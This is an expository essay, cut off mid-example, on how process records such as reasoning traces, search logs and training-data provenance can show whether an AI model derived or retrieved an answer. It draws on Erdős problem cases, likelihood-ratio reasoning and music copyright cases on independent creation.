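# Process records as evidence that a model generalized rather than memorized

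## What it means for a model to derive an answer rather than retrieve it

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to continue text it is given. When it gives a correct answer, it may have worked the answer out or reproduced something from its training text. The difference matters for predicting how the model will do on a problem that nobody has solved, and it matters to whoever wrote the text. Process records (drafts, tool logs, reasoning traces and anything else produced on the way to the answer) are one kind of evidence about which happened.

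In January 2026, a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős raised the question of whether a model had derived its answer or retrieved it. Problem #728 on Thomas Bloom's website asks how large a + b − n can be when a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. Kevin Barreto gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, then ran Harmonic's Aristotle system on the model's informal argument. Aristotle writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it produced a complete proof on 6 January. KoishiChan, a forum participant who had previously found older solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first, searched the literature and found none for this one. Other participants asked Carl Pomerance, who had published on a closely related question in 2015. He replied on 11 January that a modified version of his 2015 argument should give a similar result, with the help of a lemma identical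 to one in the AI proof.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) shows that the two arguments are closely related. Both use Kummer's theorem, by which the number of times a prime p divides the binomial coefficient C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. Both also treat the base-p digits of a typical number as if they were random. But the 2015 theorem concerned a single divisor, n + k, with k fixed, while the AI proof lets k grow like log n and handles a whole binomial coefficient as the divisor. The shared lemma is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because it is a short count of multiples among consecutive integers, which is a natural step in this approach, and because Pomerance already knew of the AI proof when he proposed it. Before Pomerance's reply, the mathematician Terence Tao posted that the result appeared to be new but that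 similar results with similar proofs existed. Nobody can tell from the proof whether the model worked it out or adapted a paper it had been trained on.

### How one model comes to do both

During training, developers have the model assign probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. They then adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability, and they repeat this over an enormous number of tokens. This procedure reinforces both memorized passages and general skills, because reproducing a much-copied passage word for word improves predictions on that passage, and carrying out long addition improves predictions on every sum in the text, including sums that occur only once. Both kinds of learning end up in the same weights, so an investigator has no separate store of documents to search.

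Small differences in training settings can determine whether a network learns brittle shortcuts or rules that hold for new cases. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which the same network, trained on the same data, learned shortcuts under some settings and rules under others. Sometimes the rules appeared only after a long delay.

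Computing a new answer usually also requires room for intermediate steps. A single pass through the network performs a fixed amount of computation, so it generally cannot complete a calculation whose length depends on the problem. If the model writes down its intermediate results, it can read them back and continue for as many steps as the problem needs. This text is called its reasoning trace.

Recall and computation also help each other. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of case studies with Google's models, reports that the models brought up obscure theorems that a researcher did not know and carried techniques from one field to another. In one case, the model drew on theorems from the literature but itself recast an open question about arrangements of unit vectors as one about minimizing energy over probability measures on a sphere.

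### Why a correct answer does not settle it

A proof's correctness does not depend on where the proof came from, so even the strictest checking available cannot show whether a model derived it or retrieved it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested AI models on 68 open problems with a checker that compiles each submission in isolation. The checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the intended statement, assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes a replay of every step through Lean's core program. These conditions stop a model from cheating on the mathematics, but a proof copied line by line from a journal and translated into Lean would meet all of them.

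Adamczewski and Bloom guard against copying by choosing open problems, which have no complete solution to copy. This safeguard is only as reliable as the label "open". Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), that on the Erdős website the label has roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Most of the problems Adamczewski and Bloom chose had received decades of attention, which makes a forgotten solution much less likely.

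Finding an older solution does not prove that the model copied it. Earlier proofs may have influenced GPT-5.2 Pro's answer to Erdős problem #281, but Tao judged the model's proof "rather different" from them, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

### The range between copying and invention

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay on how mathematicians should respond to AI, lists things that announcements of AI results often leave out, including the number of attempts, the amount of human help, and "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". Contamination ordinarily means that a test question or its answer was in the training data, but Tao's phrase makes it a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom take up the phrase and describe a range in their own words. At one end, the solution is already in the literature and the model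 reproduces it. Towards the other end, the solution applies or recombines known results, in ways that can amount to legitimate research.

There is a range of cases between retrieving an answer and deriving it. At the retrieval end is verbatim recall, where the model reproduces a passage from its training text symbol for symbol. Slightly further along, it gives the same answer in other words or another language. Erdős problem #397 shows how this could happen. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that, after GPT-5.2 Pro had solved the problem, it turned out to be from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the training text included a Chinese solution, an English proof in new notation could be a translation of it, and a search for matching strings would miss the connection.

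The next level is applying a remembered method to a case that its source did not treat, which is what problem #728 appears to be from the outside. Recombination goes further by joining results that nobody had put together. In August 2026 OpenAI published a proof by its model Astra that some groups (sets of objects that combine by fixed rules) are not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of both papers, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

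A new idea is at the far end of the range. GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to problem #1196 may be an example. The model gave it in response to a single prompt, and it seems to use a method new to problems of that kind, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. This end of the range is the hardest to certify because solutions to open problems often rearrange existing ideas, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, and even a famous problem may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed. Experts can need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

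A model derives an answer when it reaches it by steps that would have led there even if the model had never seen the answer. It retrieves an answer when it produces it because that answer, or a close version of it, was in the training data or came up in a search. Repeating a seen answer verbatim or translating it is therefore retrieval. Applying a remembered method to a new case can be derivation, and so can recombining remembered material.

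Whether a model derived an answer depends on what counts as the answer. If the answer to #728 is a proof of that particular statement, the model derived it, as far as anyone knows, because no earlier proof has been found. If the answer is the strategy of counting carries in random-looking digits, the model may have retrieved it, because the 2015 paper contains a close version. In some disputes about AI proofs, both sides agree on what the model did and disagree about what counts as the answer.

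### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues draw the distinction differently because they want to know what a benchmark score measures. Their working definition of *memorization* is reproducing a previously seen token sequence almost exactly, which typically fails once the wording changes by more than a little. Their example is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never seen the term "appeal to ignorance" could hardly derive it.

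They use *comprehension* to mean learned associations that survive paraphrase but involve no step-by-step search. For example, a model asked where Sammy might go to be where the people are can pick "populated areas" by association alone. They define *reasoning* as a search that leads from the concepts in the question to those in the answer through intermediate ones. In a search, the choice of each step and the decision to stop depend on what has been found so far, so a fixed procedure of five steps would not qualify.

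Whether a question requires reasoning depends on what the model has seen before, so contamination can turn a test of reasoning into a test of pattern completion or memory. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. If the training data included the test problem itself or a near-duplicate, the model can answer from memory.

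These categories do not match the distinction between deriving and retrieving. The second model's answer to problem 10,001 was not in its training data, so the model derived it, but in Nwadike and colleagues' terms the model did not reason. Conversely, a model can write out a long search for an answer that it remembered from the start. A trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the answer, therefore needs to be tested separately.

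### How both descriptions can be true

A model can both generalize and memorize in producing a single answer, most simply because it can retrieve some parts and derive others. The Lean proof of #728 uses Kummer's theorem from Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics, where any competent human would also have looked it up, and then proves that a number with the required digits exists.

"Generalized" and "recalled" can describe different things. Saying that a model has generalized multiplication is a claim about what it would do across many pairs of numbers, most of them new to it, whereas saying that it recalled 408 as the answer to 17 × 24 is a claim about one run. Both may be true, because a model that can multiply has quite possibly seen that answer before. Trying new pairs would test whether the model can multiply, but not whether it recalled 408. Similarly, success on new variants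 of a proof problem makes it more plausible that the model derived the original proof, but doesn't show that it did.

### The evidence, and how to weigh it

Human authors can help readers by describing the insights and false starts behind a proof, but Tao remarks that AI tools, especially proprietary ones, are opaque about how they solve problems. Process records fill part of that gap. For #728, they include a dated forum thread and the Lean file. Participants believed for a time that the second, successful attempt had relied on a human's mathematical observation, until Barreto clarified that it had not. This settled how much people had helped the model during the attempt, but not what GPT-5.2 Pro had read in training.

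Data provenance, the documented origin and history of the training data, helps establish whether a model could have memorized a paper. The model cannot have done so if the documentation is complete and does not include the paper, but the paper's presence shows only that the model had the opportunity. A memorization audit tests the trained model itself, for example by supplying the opening lines of a text and checking whether the model continues them. A correct continuation proves that the model can recite the text, but not that it did so on the occasion in dispute. Courts have long weighed comparable evidence when a songwriter claims independent creation, meaning that the work was made without copying.

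None of this evidence is likely to be conclusive alone, so one needs a way to say how much each piece is worth. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if the model derived the answer, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model retrieved the answer. Multiplying the odds one held beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards:

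odds after = odds before × P(evidence | derived) / P(evidence | retrieved)

Suppose, as an invented example, that we think derivation and retrieval equally likely before looking at any record. The model's developer then produces a reasoning trace with false starts and corrections. Such a trace accompanies 90% of derived answers and 60% of retrieved ones, since a model that remembers an answer can still write working that leads up to it. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 in favour of derivation, and its probability rises from 50% to only 60%. In a batch of 100 derived and 100 retrieved answers, 150 would come with such a trace, and 90 of those would be derived.

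With the same invented figures, a missing trace would be stronger evidence against derivation than a present trace is for it. Only 10% of derived answers lack a trace, against 40% of retrieved ones, so the ratio is 0.25 and even odds that the answer was derived fall to 1 to 4. Two traces with a ratio of 1.5 each give a combined ratio of 2.25 only if they are independent given how the answer was produced. A summary that the model wrote from its own trace adds almost no further evidence.

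The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. For Erdős problems, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts about 60 cases in which AI worked without significant human involvement and nobody has found comparable literature, and about 25 in which people later found such literature. About three in ten of these apparently new results therefore had a precedent, and the share may rise as people keep searching. This share is only a rough guide to the starting odds, because a model may have derived a result even when there was a precedent it could have retrieved.

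The 90% and 60% are harder to replace with measured values. To estimate them, researchers need answers whose origin is already known, for instance from a model whose training data they can search in full or a model whose training data they planted some of the answers in.

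## How courts decide whether a song was copied or created independently

Judges in music copyright cases also have to weigh signs of copying without a set of works of known origin for comparison. They have done so for about a century, because copyright forbids copying, not resemblance. In 1936 the American judge Learned Hand imagined a man who composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" without ever having known it. Buccafusco (2023) explains in *There's No Such Thing as Independent Creation* that this man would be the author of his own poem and would not infringe any copyright that Keats had. Such independent creation defeats a copyright claim however alike the two works are, though it does not excuse someone who reinvents a patented machine.

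### The order of proof

In the United States, a plaintiff must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected parts of the work. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered whether Led Zeppelin took the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" from "Taurus", an instrumental by the band Spirit. The court first asks whether the defendant used the earlier work at all, and then whether the defendant took enough protected material to be liable, which it calls unlawful appropriation. Only the first question concerns where the new work came from.

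Plaintiffs seldom have a confession or a witness to the copying, so they usually try to prove it by showing access and similarity. Access means that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to hear the earlier song. A plaintiff can show it by proving that someone sent the song to the defendant, or that broadcasters played it so widely that the defendant probably heard it. The plaintiff must also show similarities, such as shared mistakes, that copying explains better than coincidence, a shared source or independent creation. Buccafusco cites a case in which two companies' hair-styling models had the same mistaken second hairline.

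A jury may infer copying if the defendant had access to the earlier song and the two songs have telling similarities. The defendant can answer with evidence of independent creation, such as drafts, recordings or testimony about how the work came about. Some American decisions treat the inference as a presumption that the defendant has to rebut. In *Skidmore*, however, the Ninth Circuit puts the burden of proving copying on the plaintiff. The plaintiff must meet the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

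English courts also leave the legal burden with the person alleging copying. In the High Court's *Sheeran & Ors v Chokri & Ors* (2022), Mr Justice Zacaroli explained that proof of access and sufficient similarity shifts an evidential burden to the alleged copier, who then has to produce evidence of another origin. *Eurovision contestant and Rudimental come out on pop in copyright dispute* (2021), by the law firm RPC, lists the explanations a court has to choose between: the defendant copied the claimant, the claimant copied the defendant, both drew on a common source, or the resemblance is a coincidence.

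This shift applies only to conscious copying. Courts in both countries also hold people liable for subconscious copying, which means unknowingly reproducing a work one has encountered before. An English claimant who alleges subconscious copying must prove that the composer was familiar with the earlier work and that it caused the resemblance. Judges consider how well the composer knew the earlier song, how memorable it is, how similar the two works are, how likely a coincidence is, what else influenced the composer, and how convincing the composer's testimony is.

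### What changed when the inverse ratio rule went

On and off from 1977, the Ninth Circuit applied an "inverse ratio rule", by which strong evidence of access lowered how much similarity a plaintiff had to show. In *Skidmore*, a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges, which could overrule the court's earlier decisions, abandoned the rule, which four other federal appeals courts had rejected and only one had endorsed. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in October 2020 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *9th Circuit En Banc Ruling in Favor of Led Zeppelin*, 2020).

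The judges objected that, taken to its limit, the rule would require no similarity when access was complete, even though a work that has nothing in common with another cannot be a copy of it. Earlier panels had also applied the rule inconsistently, sometimes to decide whether the defendant had copied and sometimes to decide whether the defendant had taken too much, a question unrelated to access. The judges added that access means less now that almost everything is available on demand. A plaintiff could establish it by pointing to YouTube, Netflix or Spotify, and the owners of the most popular works would then need to show the least similarity.

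The rule would probably not have helped the plaintiff anyway. Jimmy Page admitted owning the album that contains "Taurus", though he denied knowing the song. The jury found that he and Robert Plant had had access to "Taurus", but that its original elements were not similar to "Stairway to Heaven".

Probability theory supports part of the rule. In the previous section's odds formula, access affects the starting odds, and similarity affects the likelihood ratio. A composer who certainly knew the earlier song starts with higher odds of having copied it, so less similarity is needed to reach any given level of confidence. But once it is certain that the composer heard the song, further evidence of access, such as another million sales, doesn't raise the odds.

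The Ninth Circuit dropped the rule but still accepts access as circumstantial evidence of copying. Zacaroli wrote that limited evidence of access may be enough to shift the evidential burden if the original was highly individual or intricate and the later work very close to it, but not if the original was simple and made of common elements. He also refused to count an upload as access in itself, because people upload tens of thousands of songs a day. The same caution applies to a model trained on much of the internet, because almost any text might be in its training data.

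### Two recordings that helped the defendant

In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), the Seventh Circuit considered a song that Ronald Selle had written in a single day in 1975. Three years later, Selle heard the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love" and thought he recognized his own music. His expert witness, a professor of music, compared the first eight bars of the two songs. Selle's had 34 notes and the Bee Gees' had 40, and 24 notes matched in pitch and position. The professor testified that the two songs could not have been written independently. In pretrial testimony, Maurice Gibb of the Bee Gees had mistaken a passage of Selle's song for his own.

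The Bee Gees did not read or write music. They taped their tunes for their staff to transcribe. In court they played a work tape from sessions in January 1977 at a château near Paris. On it, the brothers hum and sing parts of the tune, a keyboard player picks them up, and the notes and lyrics gradually come together. The tape does not seem to include the very beginning of the process.

The jury found for Selle anyway. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Seventh Circuit agreed with him, mainly because Selle had almost no evidence of access. He had played his song two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven companies. Eight returned it and three never replied. The judges also noted that nobody had contradicted the band's witnesses about how the band wrote its song. The expert who testified about the matching notes had not considered whether both songs drew on something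 older. An exhibit in the case set passages from the two songs beside the Beatles' "From Me to You", Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and earlier songs by Barry Gibb, and the court heard at least superficial similarities among them all.

The recording mattered more in *Smith v Dryden*, which Zacaroli decided in the High Court in 2021. Kelly-Marie Smith claimed that the chorus of Rudimental's hit "Waiting All Night" came from her song "Can You Tell Me". By the end of the trial she was accusing only James Newman, who had written the disputed part. Newman had recorded his first writing session for "Waiting All Night" as an iPhone voice memo in June 2012. Zacaroli called this memo "of critical importance", according to NIPC Law's *Copyright* (2021), a barrister's note on the case.

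Wiggin's *High Court dismisses claim for copyright infringement in pop song* describes what the judge, Zacaroli, heard on Newman's recording of himself writing the song. Newman already had the words, melody and chords of the opening line in his head when he started recording. He worked out the rest by trial and error, including the line "tell me that you need me", which Smith accused him of copying. Zacaroli took this as strong evidence of independent creation, but accepted that Newman might have arrived at that line because Smith's song was at the back of his mind.

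Zacaroli thought this unlikely because Newman had probably never heard the song. Smith had not released it commercially, and it appeared twelve minutes into a promotional video from 2007. Someone had posted the video on Vimeo in May 2012, a month before the memo, but Smith had no direct evidence that Newman had seen it. Her best link to him was a member of Rudimental who had worked on other songs of hers, but he and Newman had not yet met when the video first circulated. The phrase was also common. Newman's counsel found it in songs by 14 other artists, including Bruce Springsteen and Michael Jackson, according to EIP's *Music copyright case discusses originality requirement* (2021).

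In a case like this, the evidence about access can matter more than the memo. Suppose, as an invented example, that a session is only 1.5 times as likely to sound like trial and error if the writer is working independently as if the writer is copying subconsciously, since a half-remembered tune may also come back a piece at a time. The reasoning trace in the previous section had the same likelihood ratio, and the memo would likewise move a judge from even odds to only 60% confidence that the writer had not copied. A judge who was already 95% confident, because the writer had so little chance of hearing the other song, would end up at about 97%. The memo would be stronger evidence against a charge of deliberate copying, because someone who is copying a finished line doesn't need trial and error to find it.

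### What the "Shape of You" recordings contained

*Sheeran v Chokri* has the fullest process record of these cases. (Its official number is EWHC 827 (Ch), but Bosher's *Sheeran succeeds in 'Shape of You' music copyright infringement claim* misprints it as 187.) Sami Chokri and Ross O'Donoghue claimed that the "Oh I" phrase in Ed Sheeran's "Shape of You" came from the hook of their 2015 song "Oh Why". Both phrases climb the first four notes of the minor pentatonic scale, a five-note scale common in pop, rock and blues. "Oh I" also sounds the same as "Oh why" when sung.

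Sheeran wrote the song with Steven McCutcheon and John McDaid on 12 October 2016, over a looped marimba riff. At 11:46, McDaid's phone recorded Sheeran saying that something "might be a bit close to the bone" and then singing the disputed tune to the word "heya". At 12:29, Sheeran recorded it as "Oh I". The three men had a complete demo by 18:25. Over the next few weeks, Sheeran replaced the sung phrase with a guitar, added a saxophone-like sound, and then went back to the voices. He seems to have settled on the final version on 8 November.

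Chokri's side argued that "close to the bone" referred to "Oh Why". Zacaroli found this implausible because Sheeran would have had to drop a risky idea, bring it back 40 minutes later, and warn his co-writers about another song without their asking which one. Sheeran and McCutcheon remembered talking about "No Diggity", which Sheeran had performed and recorded. That song has a "heyo" chant on similar notes, and Zacaroli concluded that the disputed musical phrase probably grew out of it. The recordings therefore helped Sheeran by making a different source more likely, although they did not show that he had started from nothing.

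Sheeran won despite large gaps in the record. Only three of McDaid's voice notes from the day survived in their original form, 47 seconds in all, because McDaid routinely deleted the ones he did not need. Zacaroli believed McDaid, and Chokri's side eventually dropped the suggestion that the deletions were suspicious, but still argued that the gaps should count against Sheeran if the evidential burden shifted to him.

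Some of the other records were misleading. A documentary about Sheeran's album shows him talking about a song in his head, then cuts to the mixing of "Shape of You". The first scene was filmed six weeks before the writing session, and the unedited footage made clear that he meant a different song. Some of the studio's sound files were also titled "Oh Why", but a recording engineer had named them based on what they heard.

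The evidence of access was again weak. The BBC's Radio 6 Music had played "Oh Why" twice, late at night, and after more than two years the song had 12,914 views on YouTube. Chokri knew friends of Sheeran's, but nobody had evidence that any of them had passed the song on. Zacaroli found that Sheeran had not heard the song and had not copied it, either deliberately or subconsciously.

### Two accounts of composition that failed

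In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs*, the owners of the Chiffons' 1963 hit "He's So Fine" sued George Harrison over "My Sweet Lord". Harrison lost, even though he could describe how he came to write the song. He testified that he had been vamping chords on a guitar while playing with the words "Hare Krishna" and "Hallelujah", though neither he nor the other witnesses could say exactly how the tune came together. Judge Richard Owen concluded in 1976, in a passage that Buccafusco quotes, that Harrison tried different possibilities until he found a combination that pleased him. The judge thought it pleased him because "his subconscious knew it already had worked in a song" that he did not consciously remember.

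Owen concluded that Harrison came to copy through trial and error, the same kind of process that counted in Newman's favour in 2021. The main difference was access to the earlier song. According to the appeal court, as summarized by the Seventh Circuit in *Selle*, "He's So Fine" had topped the American charts for five weeks and spent seven weeks in the English top thirty. Harrison also admitted that the two songs were strikingly similar. In 1983 the appeal court upheld the finding of subconscious copying.

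In *Three Boys Music v. Bolton* (2000), the Isley Brothers claimed that Michael Bolton and Andrew Goldmark's "Love Is a Wonderful Thing" copied their 1960s song of the same name. Bolton and Goldmark offered a work tape as proof that they had written the song themselves, but the tape helped the Isley Brothers. On it, Bolton asks Goldmark whether the song they are writing is Marvin Gaye's "Some Kind of Wonderful". The courts held that the jury could infer from this question that Bolton was half remembering the Isley Brothers' song and had attributed it to the wrong singer. The jury found for the Isley Brothers, and the Ninth Circuit upheld its verdict. *Skidmore* later overruled the decision, but only on the inverse ratio rule.

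Bolton and Sheeran were both recorded worrying that they were too close to an existing song, though neither had in mind the song he was later accused of copying. The courts treated Bolton's worry as evidence of copying but Sheeran's as evidence of a different source. Bolton had grown up as a fan of the Isley Brothers, and radio and television briefly played their song during those years. Sheeran had probably never come across "Oh Why".

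In the three cases where a recording helped, the defendant had probably never heard the earlier song, while in the two where the evidence of composition failed, that song had been on the air. Five cases are too few to tell whether the recordings or the weak evidence of access made the difference, and none of them shows a recording overcoming strong evidence that the composer knew the earlier song.

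### Building blocks and combinations of them

Songwriters share a large stock of scales, chord progressions and stock phrases, which courts call building blocks. Copyright does not protect them, so anyone may copy them. Their presence in two songs is also weak evidence of copying, because two composers can easily use the same one without either having heard the other's work. Only their value as evidence matters for deciding where a work came from. The Ninth Circuit treats protection as a separate question, so a plaintiff may rely on shared unprotected elements to prove that copying took place, but not to prove that the defendant took something protected.

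The length of the shared passage matters a great deal. In *Skidmore*, the Ninth Circuit approved a jury instruction that copyright does not protect descending chromatic scales, arpeggios (chords played one note at a time) or short sequences of three notes. Twelve pitches allow only 1,728 (12 × 12 × 12) three-note sequences, and few of them are useful in a song. The court has left open whether a seven-note sequence could be original. There are about 36 million of these, although composers in any one genre use only a small share.

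Copyright can protect a combination of common elements if there are enough of them and the author has selected and arranged them in an original way. Spirit's side wanted the *Skidmore* jury to hear this rule. According to Justia's *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020), the majority held that the plaintiff had not presented such a theory at trial, but Judge Ikuta, dissenting in part, thought the jury had been kept from considering the plaintiff's central argument.

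The Ninth Circuit applied the rule in *Gray v. Hudson* (2022). Marcus Gray, a Christian rapper, claimed that Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" had copied a repeating eight-note figure from his song "Joyful Noise", and a jury awarded him and his co-writers $2.8 million. The trial judge overturned the award, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. Both figures moved in an even rhythm through a few notes of a minor scale. The court found each shared feature commonplace and their combination unoriginal.

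The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reached a similar result in *Structured Asset Sales v. Sheeran* (2024). A company with a share in Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" argued that Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" had taken its four-chord progression together with its syncopated rhythm, in which some of the chords arrive ahead of the beat. The court held that even the combination was too well explored to be original. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in June 2025. A few months earlier, a federal judge in New York had relied on the decision in rejecting a claim that Dua Lipa's "Levitating" copied two older songs. (*GEMA v OpenAI*, which a Munich court decided in November 2025, is about song lyrics stored in a model and belongs with memorization.)

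Another dispute over "Thinking Out Loud", *Griffin v. Sheeran*, did go to a jury. After *Skidmore*, the judge limited the comparison to the sheet music on file for "Let's Get It On", according to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman. In 2023 the jury found that Sheeran had created his song independently, although "Let's Get It On" is so famous that his access to it was hardly in doubt. A composer can therefore win on independent creation even if he knew the earlier song, at least where the two songs share little beyond common material.

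In *Sheeran v Chokri*, Zacaroli was more willing to treat a combination of generic elements as original. He considered the rising scale, the chant and the octave harmonies of "Oh Why" individually generic, but he would have held their combination original if he had needed to decide the point. He still found that Sheeran had not copied it. The rest of "Shape of You" readily explained each element, because the same few notes recur in the chorus, the bass line and elsewhere, and Sheeran had used most of the techniques before.

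Chokri's counsel had called the match a "one-in-a-million" chance. Zacaroli replied that this was only a starting point, since people remark on a coincidence only when there is a marked similarity. If any given new song had a one-in-a-million chance of matching the hook of "Oh Why", and people uploaded 20,000 songs a day, a match would turn up about every 50 days without any copying. To interpret the odds, an investigator needs to know how many songs could have matched and how likely a match was for a composer working with the same riff in the same genre.

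### Does anyone create independently?

Buccafusco argues that this body of law relies on outdated psychology. Courts assume that a composer either creates something new or reproduces something stored in memory, and that a jury can tell which. In 1924, Learned Hand held a composer liable for copying a tune that he sincerely did not remember, reasoning that "Everything registers somewhere in our memories". Owen reasoned similarly about Harrison. Buccafusco compares both opinions to the ideas of Freud, who thought that experience leaves permanent traces in the unconscious, and Jung, who described forgotten ideas resurfacing years later without the person recognizing them.

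Modern research has found, however, that much of what people see and hear never enters long-term memory, especially when they pay little attention. What does enter tends to fade unless they recall it. A composer who once heard a song may therefore have kept nothing of it. New ideas also depend heavily on memory. People who recall more past events tend to do better on creative tasks, and brain scans of writers and musicians at work show activity in regions associated with remembering such events.

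Buccafusco concludes that if all creation draws on memory, independent creation as the law conceives it does not exist. Courts that pretend to detect it will favour plaintiffs, and older and wealthier creators generally. One of his remedies is to abandon the doctrine of subconscious copying. A more radical one is to stop asking whether a work was copied and ask only whether it is different enough from earlier ones.

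The best reply is that courts only have to decide whether one particular song contributed to one particular passage, not whether the composer drew on nothing. Sheeran drew on a lot of pop music, and probably on "No Diggity", without copying "Oh Why". Buccafusco himself relies on this distinction. He has never heard the Wu-Tang Clan album that exists in a single copy, and he writes that if he produced a song like one on it, the only possible conclusion would be that he had created it independently. Software companies use the same reasoning in clean rooms, where they keep the people writing a new program from seeing the old one.

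Subconscious copying has experimental support too, as Buccafusco concedes. Psychologists call it cryptomnesia and have found that people mistake remembered ideas for new ones. People also credit others with their own ideas, which is a reason to doubt the inference that the courts allowed from Bolton's question to Goldmark. According to research on forgetting, repetition and attention strengthen a memory, so a hit that was on the radio for weeks is a likelier source than a song twelve minutes into a promotional video. The English requirement to prove familiarity fits this evidence better than Hand's assumption that everything registers in memory.

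Buccafusco's criticism is strongest where the earlier song is famous, the resemblance is close and the composer honestly denies copying. Nobody could observe what led Harrison to choose his notes, and Owen described how Harrison's mind had worked with more confidence than any evidence could support. In such a case, a court can at most judge how probable copying was, and it cannot check afterwards whether it was right.

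### Where the starting point came from

All the recordings in these cases begin too late to settle where the first idea came from. The Bee Gees' tape misses the opening moments, and Newman had his first line ready before he started recording. McCutcheon first saved the "Shape of You" project at 11:42, but nobody knows when he opened it. The link between "heya" and "No Diggity" depends on the writers' memories. Starting earlier would have helped only a little, because a phone cannot record where a composer's first hummed notes came from.

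A process record is much better evidence of how a song developed from its starting point than of where that starting point came from. It can show that a phrase changed in steps, that the writer tried and rejected alternatives, and who contributed what and when. It is therefore stronger evidence against a claim that the writer lifted a finished passage than against the suggestion that an old memory guided the writer's choices.

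A model's reasoning trace has the same limitation, because it begins after training has shaped the model's weights. Suppose a trace opens with the key lemma of a proof and reaches the theorem after several false starts. The false starts are some evidence that the model derived the theorem from the lemma, but they don't show whether the model had been trained on a paper containing the lemma. To find that out, an investigator has to look outside the trace, beginning with what the model could have been trained on.

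## Finding out whether the model could have seen the answer

A model has access to an answer if the answer, or a close version of it, was in its training data, its prompt or its search results. As with a songwriter who could have heard an earlier song, access shows only that copying was possible.

| Route | What to check | Who can usually check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The whole corpus, with a text search | Anyone, if the data is open; otherwise the developer |
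| Fine-tuning data | Every later dataset, with the same search | As above |
| Another model's outputs | Which models wrote training data, and what their own training data contained | The developer, often only in part |
| Users' conversations | The chats that the developer trained on | The developer |
| The prompt | The full prompt, including attached files and hidden instructions | Whoever ran the model |
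| Live or cached search | The queries and the text of every page that came back | Whoever ran the search tool |

### Routes other than pretraining

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, gets the most attention, but test answers also enter the training data at later stages. Developers fine-tune a model on smaller sets of worked examples, and many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure rewards good answers. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all its training data. The reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the developers had reported a score. The developers have since fixed the error, which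 outsiders could find only because the training data was public.

A developer can also train a model on text that another model wrote, which is called distillation. If the other model had memorized a solution, its text may contain that solution in different words. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that distilled and synthetic data can therefore still lead a model to the right answer after a developer has deleted every exact copy of a test question.

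Conversations are harder for outsiders to check. A user may paste an unpublished proof into a chat, and if the developer later trains on that chat, the model will have seen a proof that is in no public corpus. (User sessions figure in a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which a later section covers.)

Search leaves better records, because an agent (a model that acts through tools) can log its queries and the pages it opens. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used logs from agents answering medical exam questions to look for three kinds of leak. In the mildest, the search results include a web address that points to the benchmark or to a site that hosts exam questions. In a more serious leak, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording but not its answer. In the worst, the page contains both. The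 researchers matched patterns to find suspicious addresses and measured the longest stretch of text shared by the question and the page to find the question's wording. They had another model judge whether the page gave the answer.

Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, opened a page with both question and answer for 507 of 2,089 questions from the benchmark MedMCQA. It was right on 97.5% of the largest group of these questions, compared with 84.4% of those where only a suspicious web address had come up. Attributing this gap to leaks assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores on whole benchmarks by up to 4%. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another benchmark, MedQA.

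A useful log includes the text of each page as well as its address, because pages change and a search tool may return a stored copy of a page that no longer exists.

### How to search trillions of words

Reading a whole corpus for every query would take far too long, so search engines for training data sort it in advance. One way is to build a suffix array. A suffix of a text is everything from some position to the end. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, illustrate the idea with the string "aabaca", which has six suffixes. In alphabetical order, with their starting positions counted from 0, they are:

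a (5), aabaca (0), abaca (1), aca (3), baca (2), ca (4)

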